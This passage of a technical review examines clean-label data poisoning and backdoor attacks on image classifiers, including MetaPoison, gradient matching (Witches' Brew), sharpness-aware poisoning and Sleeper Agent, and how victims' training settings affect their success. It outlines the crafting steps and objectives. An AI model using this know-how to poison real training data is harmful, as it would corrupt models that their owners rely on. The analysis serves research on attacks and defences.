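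The poisons' features did not match the target's in that experiment. In victims trained from scratch, the target's features moved steadily towards the poisons' class over the epochs. MetaPoison can therefore work without a fixed feature extractor.

Geiping and colleagues measured lower success rates for MetaPoison, at 35% (standard error 11 points) against a six-layer network with ε at 32 and 42.5% (standard error 8 points) against ResNet-18 with ε at 16. Their victims trained with momentum, weight decay, crops and flips, none of which MetaPoison simulates by default. That may explain some of the gap, but the two groups also used different targets and different limits on pixel changes.

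Huang and colleagues reported that the attack takes 5,760 forward and backward passes, or about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons. Geiping and colleagues pointed out that each simulated step takes about as much computation as an epoch of training, because it involves clean images as well as poisons. By their count, the attack takes nearly 8,900 epochs, including the surrogates' own training, which is enough to train more than 200 of their 40-epoch victims. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet, which has more than a million images, would take over 500 GPU-days.

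### What each part contributes

Huang and colleagues removed or varied the parts of the method one at a time and found that the number of surrogate networks mattered most. Poisons crafted on one network were ineffective. Success rose as more networks were used, then levelled off at around 24 networks.

The evidence for restarts is weaker. The success rate was 60% with restarts and 51% when the surrogates kept their original initialisations throughout crafting. Huang and colleagues call the improvement modest but significant, but if each rate comes from 100 victims, the nine-point difference has a standard error of about seven points and could be due to chance. A small effect would make sense, because the 24 surrogates already have different initialisations.

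Simulating a single step produced clearly worse poisons. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Huang and colleagues chose two because it took the least computation of the numbers that worked.

The number of poisons crafted together also mattered. Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisoned dogs together and drew random subsets of 500. These gave lower adversarial losses than the six directly crafted sets that had fooled about half of their victims, using the same base photographs. So the poisons don't need to act as a complete set, which helps an attacker who can't control which images a scraper picks up. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier, much as extra weights make a network easier to train, but they didn't test this.

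Their main experiments with different budgets all used subsets of the same 5,000 poisons, crafted from an entire class. The success rates for a 1% budget therefore assume an attacker who could craft poisons from the whole class and then insert a tenth of them into the training data.

### Why not simulate the whole run?

It may seem odd that two steps can stand in for 80,000. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem by Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), who proved in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that an attacker, or anyone else with a nested problem, can differentiate through only the last $K$ steps of the inner optimisation at a limited cost in accuracy. In the simplest case the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

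$$(1-\eta\mu)^K$$

where $\mu$ is the least curvature of the inner loss in any direction. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be positive, so that the loss curves upward in every direction. A deep network's loss does not generally do this, because many different weights fit the data equally well.

Even where the theorem holds, it gives little support for such a small $K$. If $\eta\mu$ is 0.01, two steps reduce the bound by only 2%, and reducing it to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 460 steps. The theorem also concerns the last steps before a solution, whereas MetaPoison takes its two steps from the middle of training. The experiment with different numbers of steps is better evidence for a small $K$.

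Another reason to keep the simulation short is that derivatives computed through a long optimisation can become less accurate before they improve. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) shows that leaving the early steps out of the differentiation reduces this problem, and that starting each inner optimisation from the previous one's result does too. MetaPoison similarly carries the surrogates' weights forward and differentiates through only the latest two steps.

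Differentiating through a whole training run has since become feasible. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) store a few of the run's intermediate states and recompute the others as needed, which gives exact gradients even for models with billions of parameters. For ordinary training routines, however, these gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues had to change the training itself, for example by scaling down the network's output and moving its normalisation layers. Their poisoning then cut overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

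That attack assumes the attacker has the victim's learning algorithm. The method also has to fix the order of the images, the augmentation and every other random choice so that it can replay the run exactly. An outsider who did this would have the exact gradient for a run that the victim will never carry out. They would still need to average over many runs, and each would take much more computation.

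### Crafting for the worst nearby model

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, look for poisons that work on the least favourable model the victim might end up with. Ideally the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, find the one with the highest adversarial loss, and lower the loss on that one. Since nobody can search all such models, He and colleagues search only a small neighbourhood of one surrogate's weights $\theta^*$:

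$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(\Delta)+v\big)$$

The vector $v$ is a change to the weights, and $\rho$ is its maximum length. The sharpness of a loss is how much it can rise when the weights change by at most $\rho$, so this objective favours poisons whose effect persists when the weights shift slightly.

Finding the worst $v$ exactly would be expensive, so He and colleagues take a single step in the direction in which the adversarial loss rises fastest:

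$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|_2}$$

They then replace the gradient of the adversarial loss at $\theta^*$ in an existing attack with the gradient at $\theta^*+\hat v$. For targeted poisoning, the existing attack is gradient matching. In this version, they take $\theta^*$ from a network trained on clean data and keep it fixed during crafting, although the objective is defined with weights trained on the poisons.

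The neighbourhood is also very small for a ResNet-18, which has eleven million weights. He and colleagues set its radius, $\rho$, to 0.05, and two networks trained from different random starts end up much further apart than that. The search therefore doesn't include a real victim's weights. Any benefit must come indirectly, from poisons being less closely fitted to one set of weights. The results are at least consistent with this, since the success rate rose from 76.5% at a radius of 0.01 to 82.1% at 0.1, then fell to 69.3% at 0.5.

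With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, the sharpness-aware version raised the success rate of gradient matching from 72.9% to 80.1% at ε = 16, from 35.4% to 48.4% at ε = 8, and from 10.3% to 16.7% at ε = 4. The reported standard errors are around three points, so the gain at ε = 16 could be chance, but the gain at ε = 8 is unlikely to be. MetaPoison reached 42.5%, 28.1% and 5.2% in the same tests, below both versions of gradient matching. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, the sharpness-aware version raised the rate from 62.1% to 86.8%.

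He and colleagues then kept crafting the poisons on ResNet-18 but changed how the victim trained. The table lists the ordinary attack's result first and the sharpness-aware version's second. The backdoor attack is Sleeper Agent, a relative of gradient matching. The last column covers an attack that alters every training image to ruin the model's accuracy, so lower numbers there mean a stronger attack.

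| Victim's training | Targeted success | Backdoor success | Accuracy after general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, ResNet-18 | 73.1% → 80.1% | 91.8% → 97.1% | 21.2% → 10.9% |
| Adam | 80.2% → 85.4% | 92.3% → 97.7% | 19.7% → 10.4% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 82.4% → 90.3% | 97.8% → 100% | 22.6% → 11.2% |
| Mixup | 58.4% → 65.5% | 69.7% → 76.5% | 40.8% → 36.7% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 74.3% → 80.7% | 79.9% → 85.3% | 28.9% → 11.3% |
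| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% → 75.2% | 30.2% → 37.6% | 21.5% → 11.9% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% → 47.6% | 31.9% → 37.4% | 35.3% → 20.2% |
| Pre-trained vision transformer | 36.2% → 41.5% | 24.7% → 26.3% | 40.6% → 36.5% |

The sharpness-aware version is stronger in every row. For targeted attacks, its lead over the ordinary version is about five to eight points whether or not the victim's training has changed. Mixup weakens the ordinary attack by 14.7 points and the sharpness-aware one by 14.6. Switching to VGG11 weakens them by 30.2 and 32.5 points. So the method makes targeted poisons stronger in general, but these results don't show that it makes them less sensitive to a training mismatch. The clearest evidence of reduced sensitivity comes from the general-damage attack. When the victim used sharpness-aware training, accuracy recovered by 7.7 points against the ordinary attack and by only 0.4 against the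 sharpness-aware one.

That resistance has limits. Adversarial training, in which the victim trains on images altered to fool the network, raised accuracy from 10.9% to 73.2% against the same sharpness-aware attack, compared with the roughly 85% it typically reaches on clean CIFAR-10.

He et al. also tried a 500-epoch run and a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. The sharpness-aware attacks still outperformed the ordinary ones, but these tests covered only backdoors and attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. For targeted attacks, training the victim for 160 epochs instead of 40 lowered the success rate, with or without the sharpness-aware step.

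Averaging over surrogates still helps when the attacker uses the worst-case search. Going from one surrogate to eight raised the targeted attack's success rate from 80.0% to 87.1%, but increased crafting time from 157 to 1,562 seconds. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea beyond images, to fake data planted in recommender systems, again to stop the poisons from overfitting to a fixed surrogate.

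### The settings that crafting leaves fixed

Neither method varies the training settings themselves. An attacker who wanted to allow for unknown settings $s$ would choose a plausible distribution $p(s)$ over learning rates, batch sizes and regularisers, and minimise

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim p}\,\mathbb E_{\omega}\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta;s,\omega)\big)\Big]$$

MetaPoison samples only the inner average. In the main experiments, every surrogate used the same learning rate and batch size, without weight decay or augmentation. In the earlier version, Huang and colleagues noted that crafting could also average over unknown regularisation constants, but there too they used a single setting. An attacker could easily draw new settings each time a surrogate restarts. However, the gradients would probably vary more between surrogates, so the attacker might need more surrogates to get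 an equally steady average.

The sharpness-aware method for targeted attacks simulates no training steps. The learning rate, batch size and regularisation affect it only through the clean surrogate's training. The weight change $\hat v$ is the one that most raises the adversarial loss, and there is no particular reason to expect a larger learning rate or stronger weight decay to move the weights in that direction. MetaPoison's poisons nevertheless kept most of their effect when Huang and colleagues changed the victims' settings, so training runs under different settings must have much in common.

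## Crafting by matching gradients

MetaPoison predicts how poisons will change a victim by simulating a few steps of its training. Witches' Brew, the attack by Geiping and colleagues, instead imitates the effect of a mislabelled example, without simulating any steps. An attacker who could choose labels could easily succeed by adding the photograph of the bird to the training set with the label "dog". Whenever the victim trained on that example, its gradient would move the weights towards classifying the bird as a dog. A clean-label attacker can't add it, but can alter 500 real dog photographs so that their combined gradient moves the weights in a similar direction.

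### The objective and the algorithm

Write $g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss, which is the gradient the mislabeled bird would produce, and $G_p(\Delta,\theta)$ for the sum of the poisons' training gradients:

$$G_p(\Delta,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Ideally the poisons' average gradient would equal $g_{\text{adv}}$ at every set of weights the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues considered this infeasible because the lengths of gradients vary so much during training. They match only the direction, by minimising

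$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\,G_p(\Delta,\theta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\;\|G_p(\Delta,\theta)\|}$$

The fraction is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients are taken with respect to the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the feature extractor.

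In outline, the attacker goes through four steps:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data, or download one, and keep its weights fixed. Choose training images from the class whose label the target should receive.
2. Give each chosen image a random change within ε.
3. Compute $\mathcal B$, adjust the pixels to lower it, and cut any change larger than ε back to ε. Do this 250 times, with random crops and flips applied to the poisons.
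4. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

The calculation uses only the poisons, the target and one trained network, so it takes far less compute than MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four GPU-hours. They altered 0.05% of the images, with ε at 8, and the attack succeeded on 80% of ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. They tested ten targets with one victim each, so the standard error is about 13 points.

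### When a training step lowers the adversarial loss

Suppose the victim uses plain gradient descent on the whole training set. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be its training gradient at the current weights, $\eta$ its learning rate and $\gamma$ the angle between $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$. Suppose also that the adversarial loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\kappa$ times the distance the weights move. The number $\kappa$ is the smoothness constant. For any smooth function, the descent lemma limits how far the value after a step $d$ can exceed a straight-line prediction:

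$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+d)\le\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\langle g_{\text{adv}},d\rangle+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|d\|^2$$

The victim's step is $d=-\eta\,g_{\text{train}}$. Substituting it gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\eta\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{train}}\|\cos\gamma+\frac{\kappa\eta^2}{2}\|g_{\text{train}}\|^2$$

The middle term is the fall that alignment produces, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. The adversarial loss is certain to fall when the middle term is larger, which happens when

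$$\eta\kappa<2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|}$$

Geiping and colleagues invert this ratio in their main text, putting the training gradient in the numerator, but print it correctly in their appendix. The appendix also omits the ½ from the descent lemma, so its condition lacks the factor of 2. The condition is still valid, but stricter than necessary.

If the alignment is 0.05 and the adversarial gradient is four times as long as the training gradient, the limit on $\eta\kappa$ is 2 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.4. When the victim's $\eta\kappa$ is 0.1, the adversarial loss must fall. In units of $\eta\|g_{\text{train}}\|^2$, alignment lowers it by 0.2 and curvature raises it by at most 0.05. If the victim raises the learning rate tenfold, $\eta\kappa$ becomes 1. Alignment still lowers the loss by 0.2, but curvature can now raise it by up to 0.5, so the loss might rise. It might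 also fall, because keeping $\eta\kappa$ below the limit is sufficient but not necessary for a decrease.

The limit rises as the victim fits its training data. The training gradient shrinks with the training loss, while the adversarial gradient stays large as long as the network confidently classifies the bird as a bird. If the ratio grows from 4 to 40 at the same alignment, the limit rises from 0.4 to 4, and even the tenfold learning rate is safely below it. Inverting the ratio would lead to the opposite prediction, that poisons become more fragile as training goes on.

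Each step is proportional to the training gradient and shrinks with it, so a looser condition doesn't mean that late steps achieve more. This creates a problem for the second half of the proposition, where Geiping and colleagues state that if the alignment stays above some fixed positive value, the adversarial gradient tends to zero and the victim reaches a stationary point of the adversarial loss. Their proof treats every step as if it were as large as the condition allows.

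The conclusion can fail even in a model with one weight $w$. Let the training loss be $w^2/2$, and let the adversarial loss be a smooth S-shaped curve that rises with $w$. A victim that starts at $w=1$ with a small learning rate moves towards 0, and every step lowers both losses. It settles at 0, where the gradient of the training loss is zero but the gradient of the adversarial loss is not. Poisons can likewise remain aligned throughout a run without changing the target's label before training stops.

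### What the condition leaves out

Real victims rarely use plain gradient descent. With momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient produces steps ten times as long as they would be without momentum, and their direction depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Minibatch noise averages out of the alignment term but increases the squared step length in the curvature term, so the true limit is lower. Victims also compute their gradients on randomly cropped and flipped images. A network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, strictly has no smoothness constant, because its gradient can jump.

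The largest gap is that the attacker aligns the gradients only at the weights of a finished surrogate. A victim that trains for 40 epochs with batches of 128 takes about 15,600 steps from a random start and may never come near those weights. Without a perturbation bound, the attacker could turn each poison into a copy of the target, which would align the gradients at any weights. With the bound ε at 8 or 16, only experiments can show how well the alignment carries over to the victim's weights.

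Work on test-time attacks gives some reason to doubt that these poisons survive a change in learning rate. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to compare the gradients of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with those of networks trained at other rates. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 at the higher rates and approached 0 as the rate fell. However, these were gradients with respect to an image's pixels, while a poison depends on gradients with respect to the weights.

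The proposition also concerns the gradient of the whole training set, but $\mathcal B$ contains only the poisons. If $G_c$ is the sum of the clean images' gradients, a full-batch step lowers the adversarial loss, to a first approximation, only when

$$\langle g_{\text{adv}},G_p\rangle+\langle g_{\text{adv}},G_c\rangle>0$$

The clean images normally work against the attack because they include thousands of correctly labeled birds. The poisons make up 1% of the data and have to outweigh the clean images, so the length of their combined gradient matters as well as its direction. The cosine objective does not measure length.

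Geiping and colleagues tested whether the poisons kept training gradients aligned with the adversarial gradient. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data, and averaged the alignment across all batches in each epoch. Both networks had positive alignment early in training. The clean network's alignment later became negative, so ordinary training was making it less likely to give the target the attacker's label. The poisoned network's alignment stayed positive throughout.

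Geiping and colleagues consider the sign of the average more important than its size, because the average includes batches with no poisons. At a 1% budget, about 28% of batches of 128 contain none. The measurement supports the central assumption for victims whose settings match the attacker's guess, but Geiping and colleagues did not repeat it under other learning rates or batch sizes.

### Which parts of the method matter

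Geiping and colleagues tested variations of the method on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, ε at 16, and eight ResNet-18 victims for each of ten targets. The full method succeeded 91.25% of the time. Matching gradients by Euclidean distance, which penalises differences in both length and direction, reduced success to 61.25%. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors were about six and ten points and both tests used the same targets. Cutting the 250 pixel updates to 50 reduced success to 40%. Replacing the usual classification loss with the one MetaPoison uses gave 77.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

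Euclidean matching probably does worse because the attacker can easily reduce the distance by lengthening the poisons' gradient, even if it points only roughly the right way. That gradient starts out much shorter than the target's because a fully trained surrogate already fits the dog photographs. But when Geiping and colleagues narrowed ResNet-18 from its usual 64 channels to fewer than 16, Euclidean matching became the stronger attack.

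They also replaced gradient matching with the objectives of earlier attacks, keeping the rest of their procedure the same. On ResNet-18, success was 90% with gradient matching, 3.75% with bullseye polytope and 1.25% with feature collision. On a six-layer network with ε at 32, the rates were much closer, at 86.25%, 78.75% and 52.5% respectively. Gradient matching therefore had a larger advantage in the deeper network.

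The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the victim's training set, including some of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five. When the surrogate had also seen only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five runs with half the victim's data removed and three of five with 70% removed.

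They ran one test without knowing any of the victim's settings. They uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that chooses the model and training procedure, and had it train five models. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions for the target in all five runs, but was the top prediction in only one. This required an unusually large ε of 32. The poisons clearly had some effect, but by the usual measure, which counts only the top prediction, the success rate was 20% on a single target.

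### Sleeper Agent

Matching gradients becomes harder when the attacker has several targets. With the budget fixed at 1%, Geiping and colleagues reported success rates of 90% for one target, 65% for two and 36.25% for four. The targets were unrelated images with different gradients, so each received only a share of the poisons. A backdoor involves many more images, but they all carry the same trigger, so their gradients have something in common.

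*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses gradient matching to plant backdoors in networks trained from scratch. The attack averages an adversarial loss over training images from one class, each given a small coloured patch and the attacker's label. It then alters images of the attacker's class so that their gradient aligns with the gradient of that loss. The patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image at test time but never appears in the poisons.

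The plain version of this attack worked on 33.95% of the patched images, and two additions raised the figure to 85.27%. The first is to poison the images with the largest training gradients, since an image that the network already fits well has almost no gradient and contributes little to the sum. The second is to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data four times during crafting, so that its weights are closer to those of a poisoned victim. Selection alone gave 63.49%, and retraining alone gave 59.42%. Retraining eight times did no better than retraining four times.

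*Sleeper Agent* also reports the alignment in each epoch of the victim's training. It was far higher in the network trained on the full method's poisons than in a clean network. The victim started from new random weights, so the alignment carried over to weights the attacker had never used.

Retraining doesn't help every attack, and MetaPoison worked better without it. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that retraining reduced their average success against single known targets from 38% to 23.67% but helped when the target varied. The reason for the difference is unclear.

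Souri and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training hyperparameters, but their experiments only partly test this setting. Surrogates and victims used the same optimiser, momentum, batch size, weight decay and learning-rate cuts, though victims trained for 80 epochs and surrogates for 40. The initial learning rate was 0.1 for ResNets and 0.01 for MobileNetV2 and VGG11, so it differed between surrogate and victim only when their architectures did.

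Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 worked on 29.10% of patched images for MobileNetV2 and 31.96% for VGG11. The rates were 72.92% and 75.15% when the attacker crafted the poisons on the victim's own architecture. The tests don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learning rate. Crafting on several architectures, none of them the victim's, reversed part of the drop, with an average success rate of 53.6%.

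### Matching direction and magnitude

Chen and colleagues wanted poisons that would work on photographs of the target that the attacker had never seen, such as the same car from another angle. They brought the length of the gradient back into the objective by multiplying the two kinds of loss. With $\bar g_p$ for the poisons' average gradient and $\bar g_t$ for the average adversarial gradient over the known photographs, they minimise

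$$\|\bar g_t-\bar g_p\|^2\,\big(1-\cos(\bar g_t,\bar g_p)\big)$$

Chen and colleagues tracked the distance and alignment between gradients during crafting. Euclidean matching alone gave a small distance but poor alignment, while cosine matching gave good alignment without reducing the distance. The product of the two did well on both measures.

A small training step along $-\bar g_p$ lowers the adversarial loss on an image $x$ by about $\eta\,\langle g_x,\bar g_p\rangle$, where $g_x$ is the adversarial gradient for that image. If two sets of poisons are equally well aligned, the one with the longer gradient therefore lowers the loss more. Chen and colleagues proved that, to this approximation, the same holds for every image whose gradient is close enough to $\bar g_t$. When the two poison gradients point in exactly the same direction, this means within a distance of $\cos(\bar g_t,\bar g_p)\,\|\bar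 g_t\|$, which is large when the alignment is good. The approximation ignores curvature, whose term in the descent lemma grows with the square of the step, so a longer gradient helps only while the steps remain small.

They used photographs of individual cars as targets and trained victims on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and an ε of 16. With ResNet-18, the product succeeded 90.13% of the time on unseen views, compared with 82.40% for cosine matching. On a small convolutional network, the product succeeded 76.48% of the time and cosine matching 30.38%. Euclidean matching alone reached 75.43% there, which agrees with what Geiping and colleagues saw in narrow networks. The product also raised the average score for single known targets on the standard benchmark from 29.67% to 38%.

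### Changing the victim's setup

Chen and colleagues also tested victims whose setup differed from the one they had assumed when crafting the poisons. The figures below are success rates on unseen views of the cars. The first three rows use ResNet-18 for both surrogate and victim, and the others use poisons crafted on VGG11. The LeViT-384 network combines convolutions with attention layers.

| Setup | Cosine | Euclidean | Product |
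|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and victim both augment | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| Neither augments | 39.26% | 81.17% | 79.42% |
| Only the attacker augments | 12.14% | 29.13% | 33.57% |
| VGG11 to ResNet-18 (learning rate 0.01 to 0.1) | 61.13% | 69.67% | 80.17% |
| VGG11 to MobileNetV2 (learning rate 0.01 for both) | 41.46% | 74.20% | 74.42% |
| VGG11 to LeViT-384 (batch size 128 to 512, epochs 40 to 100) | 51.34% | 59.45% | 61.09% |

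A wrong guess about augmentation greatly reduced the attack's success, even though the victim's training was simpler without it. Against victims that didn't augment, the product's success rate was 79.42% when the attacker had guessed correctly and 33.57% otherwise. Adding magnitude to the objective made the attack stronger in both cases, but it was still sensitive to the attacker's guess.

The other mismatches did less damage. Poisons crafted on VGG11 worked in 80.17% of attempts against ResNet-18, only ten points below the success rate for poisons crafted on ResNet-18 itself, even though the victim's learning rate was ten times the surrogate's. The learning rate may still matter, because the step-size condition depends on $\eta\kappa$, and $\kappa$ differs between architectures. People choose a lower learning rate for VGG11 because it trains well at that rate, so $\eta\kappa$ may have changed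 much less than tenfold.

Transfer also depends heavily on the direction. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded only 17.18% of the time against VGG11. Souri and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with their backdoor, which succeeded 57.47% of the time from VGG11 to ResNet-18 and 31.96% the other way. The architecture probably matters more than the learning rate in these tests, because if the learning rate were the main obstacle, we would expect moving to the higher rate to be harder, not easier.

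In a later version of their work, Chen and colleagues poisoned the full ImageNet in a single trial, training the surrogate for 60 epochs and the victim for 120. They say that poisons crafted on a converged model usually work and that different training settings will not affect them. One trial with a longer schedule can't support such a broad claim, and their own augmentation results contradict it.

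In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) used gradient matching to protect data, marking ImageNet so that its owner can tell whether someone trained a model on it. They generated images of random noise, assigned each a random label, and altered 0.1% of the dataset so that models trained on it tend to give the noise images those labels. The marks remained detectable when the victim used a different type of augmentation or a different architecture, but with less confidence than when the settings matched.

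Detection is a much easier goal than a targeted attack. Bouaziz and colleagues use ten noise images and can count a label as a match if it is among the model's top ten predictions out of 1,000 classes. An unmarked model has a 1% chance of a match on each image, so it would get three or more matches only about once in 9,000 tests. The owner can therefore identify a marked model even if most of the images don't match. An attacker with a single target succeeds only if the model's top prediction for that image is the chosen label.

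## Changing the learning rate and batch size

When an attacker moves poisons from one architecture to another, the learning rate often changes too, so it is hard to tell which change weakened the attack. Huang and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. They used MetaPoison to craft poisoned dog images on a six-layer network, with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 125 and no weight decay or augmentation. Then they trained victims with other learning rates, batch sizes and kinds of regularisation. The poison budget was 1%, and they trained 30 victims for each of ten target bird images.

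The paper describes the poisons as "overall quite robust". Random crops and flips, and large changes in learning rate or batch size, caused "some, but not substantial degradation in success". The paper doesn't list weight decay among the settings that weakened the attack. The success rates appear only in a bar chart, and the text doesn't give the size of the learning rate and batch size changes.

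This test could have missed a small drop. If Huang and colleagues trained 30 victims per bird for each setting, they had 300 victims per setting. With that many, the randomness of training alone gives the difference between two rates near 50% a standard error of about four percentage points. They also tested only ten birds, and other targets might be more sensitive to these settings.

In an earlier version of the work, Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on ResNet-20 with two randomly chosen targets and ε at 16. They tried three changes: doubling the batch size and learning rate together, to 250 and 0.2; replacing momentum with plain SGD; and adding weight decay and augmentation. They called the poisons "astonishingly robust", though the results varied somewhat between targets. Removing momentum was probably a harder test than the doubling, because it makes the steps much shorter at the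 same learning rate, whereas doubling the batch size and learning rate together changes training little.

### What batch size does to a poison

If 500 of 50,000 images are poisons, they make up 1% of an average batch, whatever its size. Batch size does change how evenly they are spread across batches. The chance that a batch of $B$ images contains no poison is about $0.99^B$.

| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Average poisons per batch | Chance of no poison | Steps per epoch with a poison |
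|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 444 |
| 125 | 400 | 1.25 | 28% | 286 |
| 250 | 200 | 2.5 | 8% | 184 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 99 |

It might seem that a victim with small batches would escape the poisons, since most of its steps contain none. But a poison that does turn up in a small batch has more influence on that step, because the victim averages over fewer images. One poison supplies 4% of the gradient's terms in a batch of 25 and 0.4% in a batch of 250. Over a whole epoch, these effects roughly cancel. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on training image $i$ and the weights don't move far in one epoch, plain SGD changes them by about

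$$\theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_{\text{start}}\approx-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta_{\text{start}})$$

The sum includes every training image once, so the 500 poisons contribute the same 500 terms however the victim groups them. Doubling $B$ at a fixed learning rate halves the effect of clean and poisoned images alike, much like halving the learning rate. Doubling both leaves $\eta/B$ unchanged. The noise from drawing batches at random also depends on this ratio. If the victim drew each batch independently, the variance of the total movement over an epoch would be proportional to $N(\eta/B)^2$.

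The approximation is poor early in training, when the weights move quickly. It also doesn't account for batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using their average and spread within the batch. The network in the sweep uses these layers, so a poison's gradient depends on the other images in its batch. A poison crafted in batches of 125 therefore has to work in batches with a different mix of images. The limited damage in the sweep suggests that this difference matters little.

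### What the learning rate and training length do

Because many sets of weights fit the data, the learning rate can affect where training ends as well as how quickly it gets there. When the learning rate is low, the steps follow a nearly smooth curve through the space of weights. Halving the rate then means taking twice as many steps to cover the same stretch, and the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough measure of how far along the curve the victim gets. The victims that Huang and colleagues trained with the baseline settings took 40,000 steps at 0.1, then 20,000 at 0.01 and 20,000 at 0.001:

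$$40{,}000\times0.1+20{,}000\times0.01+20{,}000\times0.001=4{,}220$$

About 95% of this total comes before the first learning-rate cut. A victim that started at a learning rate of 0.01 and made the same cuts would reach only 422, roughly where the baseline victim was after 11 epochs. MetaPoison's surrogates cover that part of training, which may help explain why a lower learning rate does limited harm to these poisons. There is less reason to expect the same of gradient matching with a single, fully trained surrogate.

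A high learning rate does more than speed up the same journey. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, and the victim is a distance $d$ from the bottom of the valley in that direction. One step of plain gradient descent changes the distance to

$$d_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta h)\,d$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $h$ is greater than 2, the victim overshoots and ends up further from the bottom of the valley than it started. At a learning rate of 0.1, it can settle only in valleys with curvature below 20, while at 0.01 the limit is 200. If the weights that misclassify the target lie mostly in narrow valleys, a higher learning rate would keep the victim away from them. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Most victims also cut the learning rate later in training, so they can settle in narrower valleys near the end. The step-size condition for gradient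 matching likewise guarantees progress only when the steps are short enough.

Training length matters less once the learning rate has fallen. In the earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues saw attack success rise over the first 50 epochs. They usually stopped there to save time, but reported that the result after 100 epochs was almost always the same. Their standard schedule cut the learning rate after epochs 40, 60 and 80, so the second half of training moved the weights relatively little. A longer period at a high learning rate could have a larger effect. Gradient matching, for instance, weakened when He and colleagues extended training from 40 to 160 epochs.

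### Victims with hidden settings

Google's Cloud AutoML is a harder test because users can choose only a time budget and a grade of model speed, and the service hides all other settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had poisoned using ResNet20. In their other tests, poisons made with ResNet20 had success rates above 70% on different networks. The team trained 20 AutoML models, two for each of ten target birds, and reported success rates above 15% with poison budgets as low as 0.5%. Accuracy on other images hardly changed.

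With 20 models, a rate slightly above 15% means about three or four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 40%. Some clean networks may also mistake a bird for a dog, and Huang and colleagues give no rate for unpoisoned AutoML models in their text. When they trained ResNet20 with the settings they had assumed, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at a 1% budget. The comparison isn't exact because the budgets differ, but the hidden AutoML system seems to have been much harder to poison.

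The AutoML test of Witches' Brew on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. Geiping and colleagues succeeded with only one model in five, even with twice the poison budget and four times the ε of their successful attack on ResNet-18. The AutoML models classified 69% of clean test images correctly, so the weaker result can't be due to a failure to train.

All five models ranked the attacker's label, "Labrador retriever", among their top five predictions for the target, an otter. This is hard to interpret because an unpoisoned model might also rank that label in its top five, and Geiping and colleagues don't report how often that happens. One success in five models is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

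Neither AutoML test can show how much of the poisons' drop in effectiveness came from the learning rate or batch size, because the service may also have used a different architecture, resized the images, augmented them or started from pre-trained weights. These other differences probably mattered more, since the poisons lost little effectiveness in the sweep.

### Learning rates for an image generator

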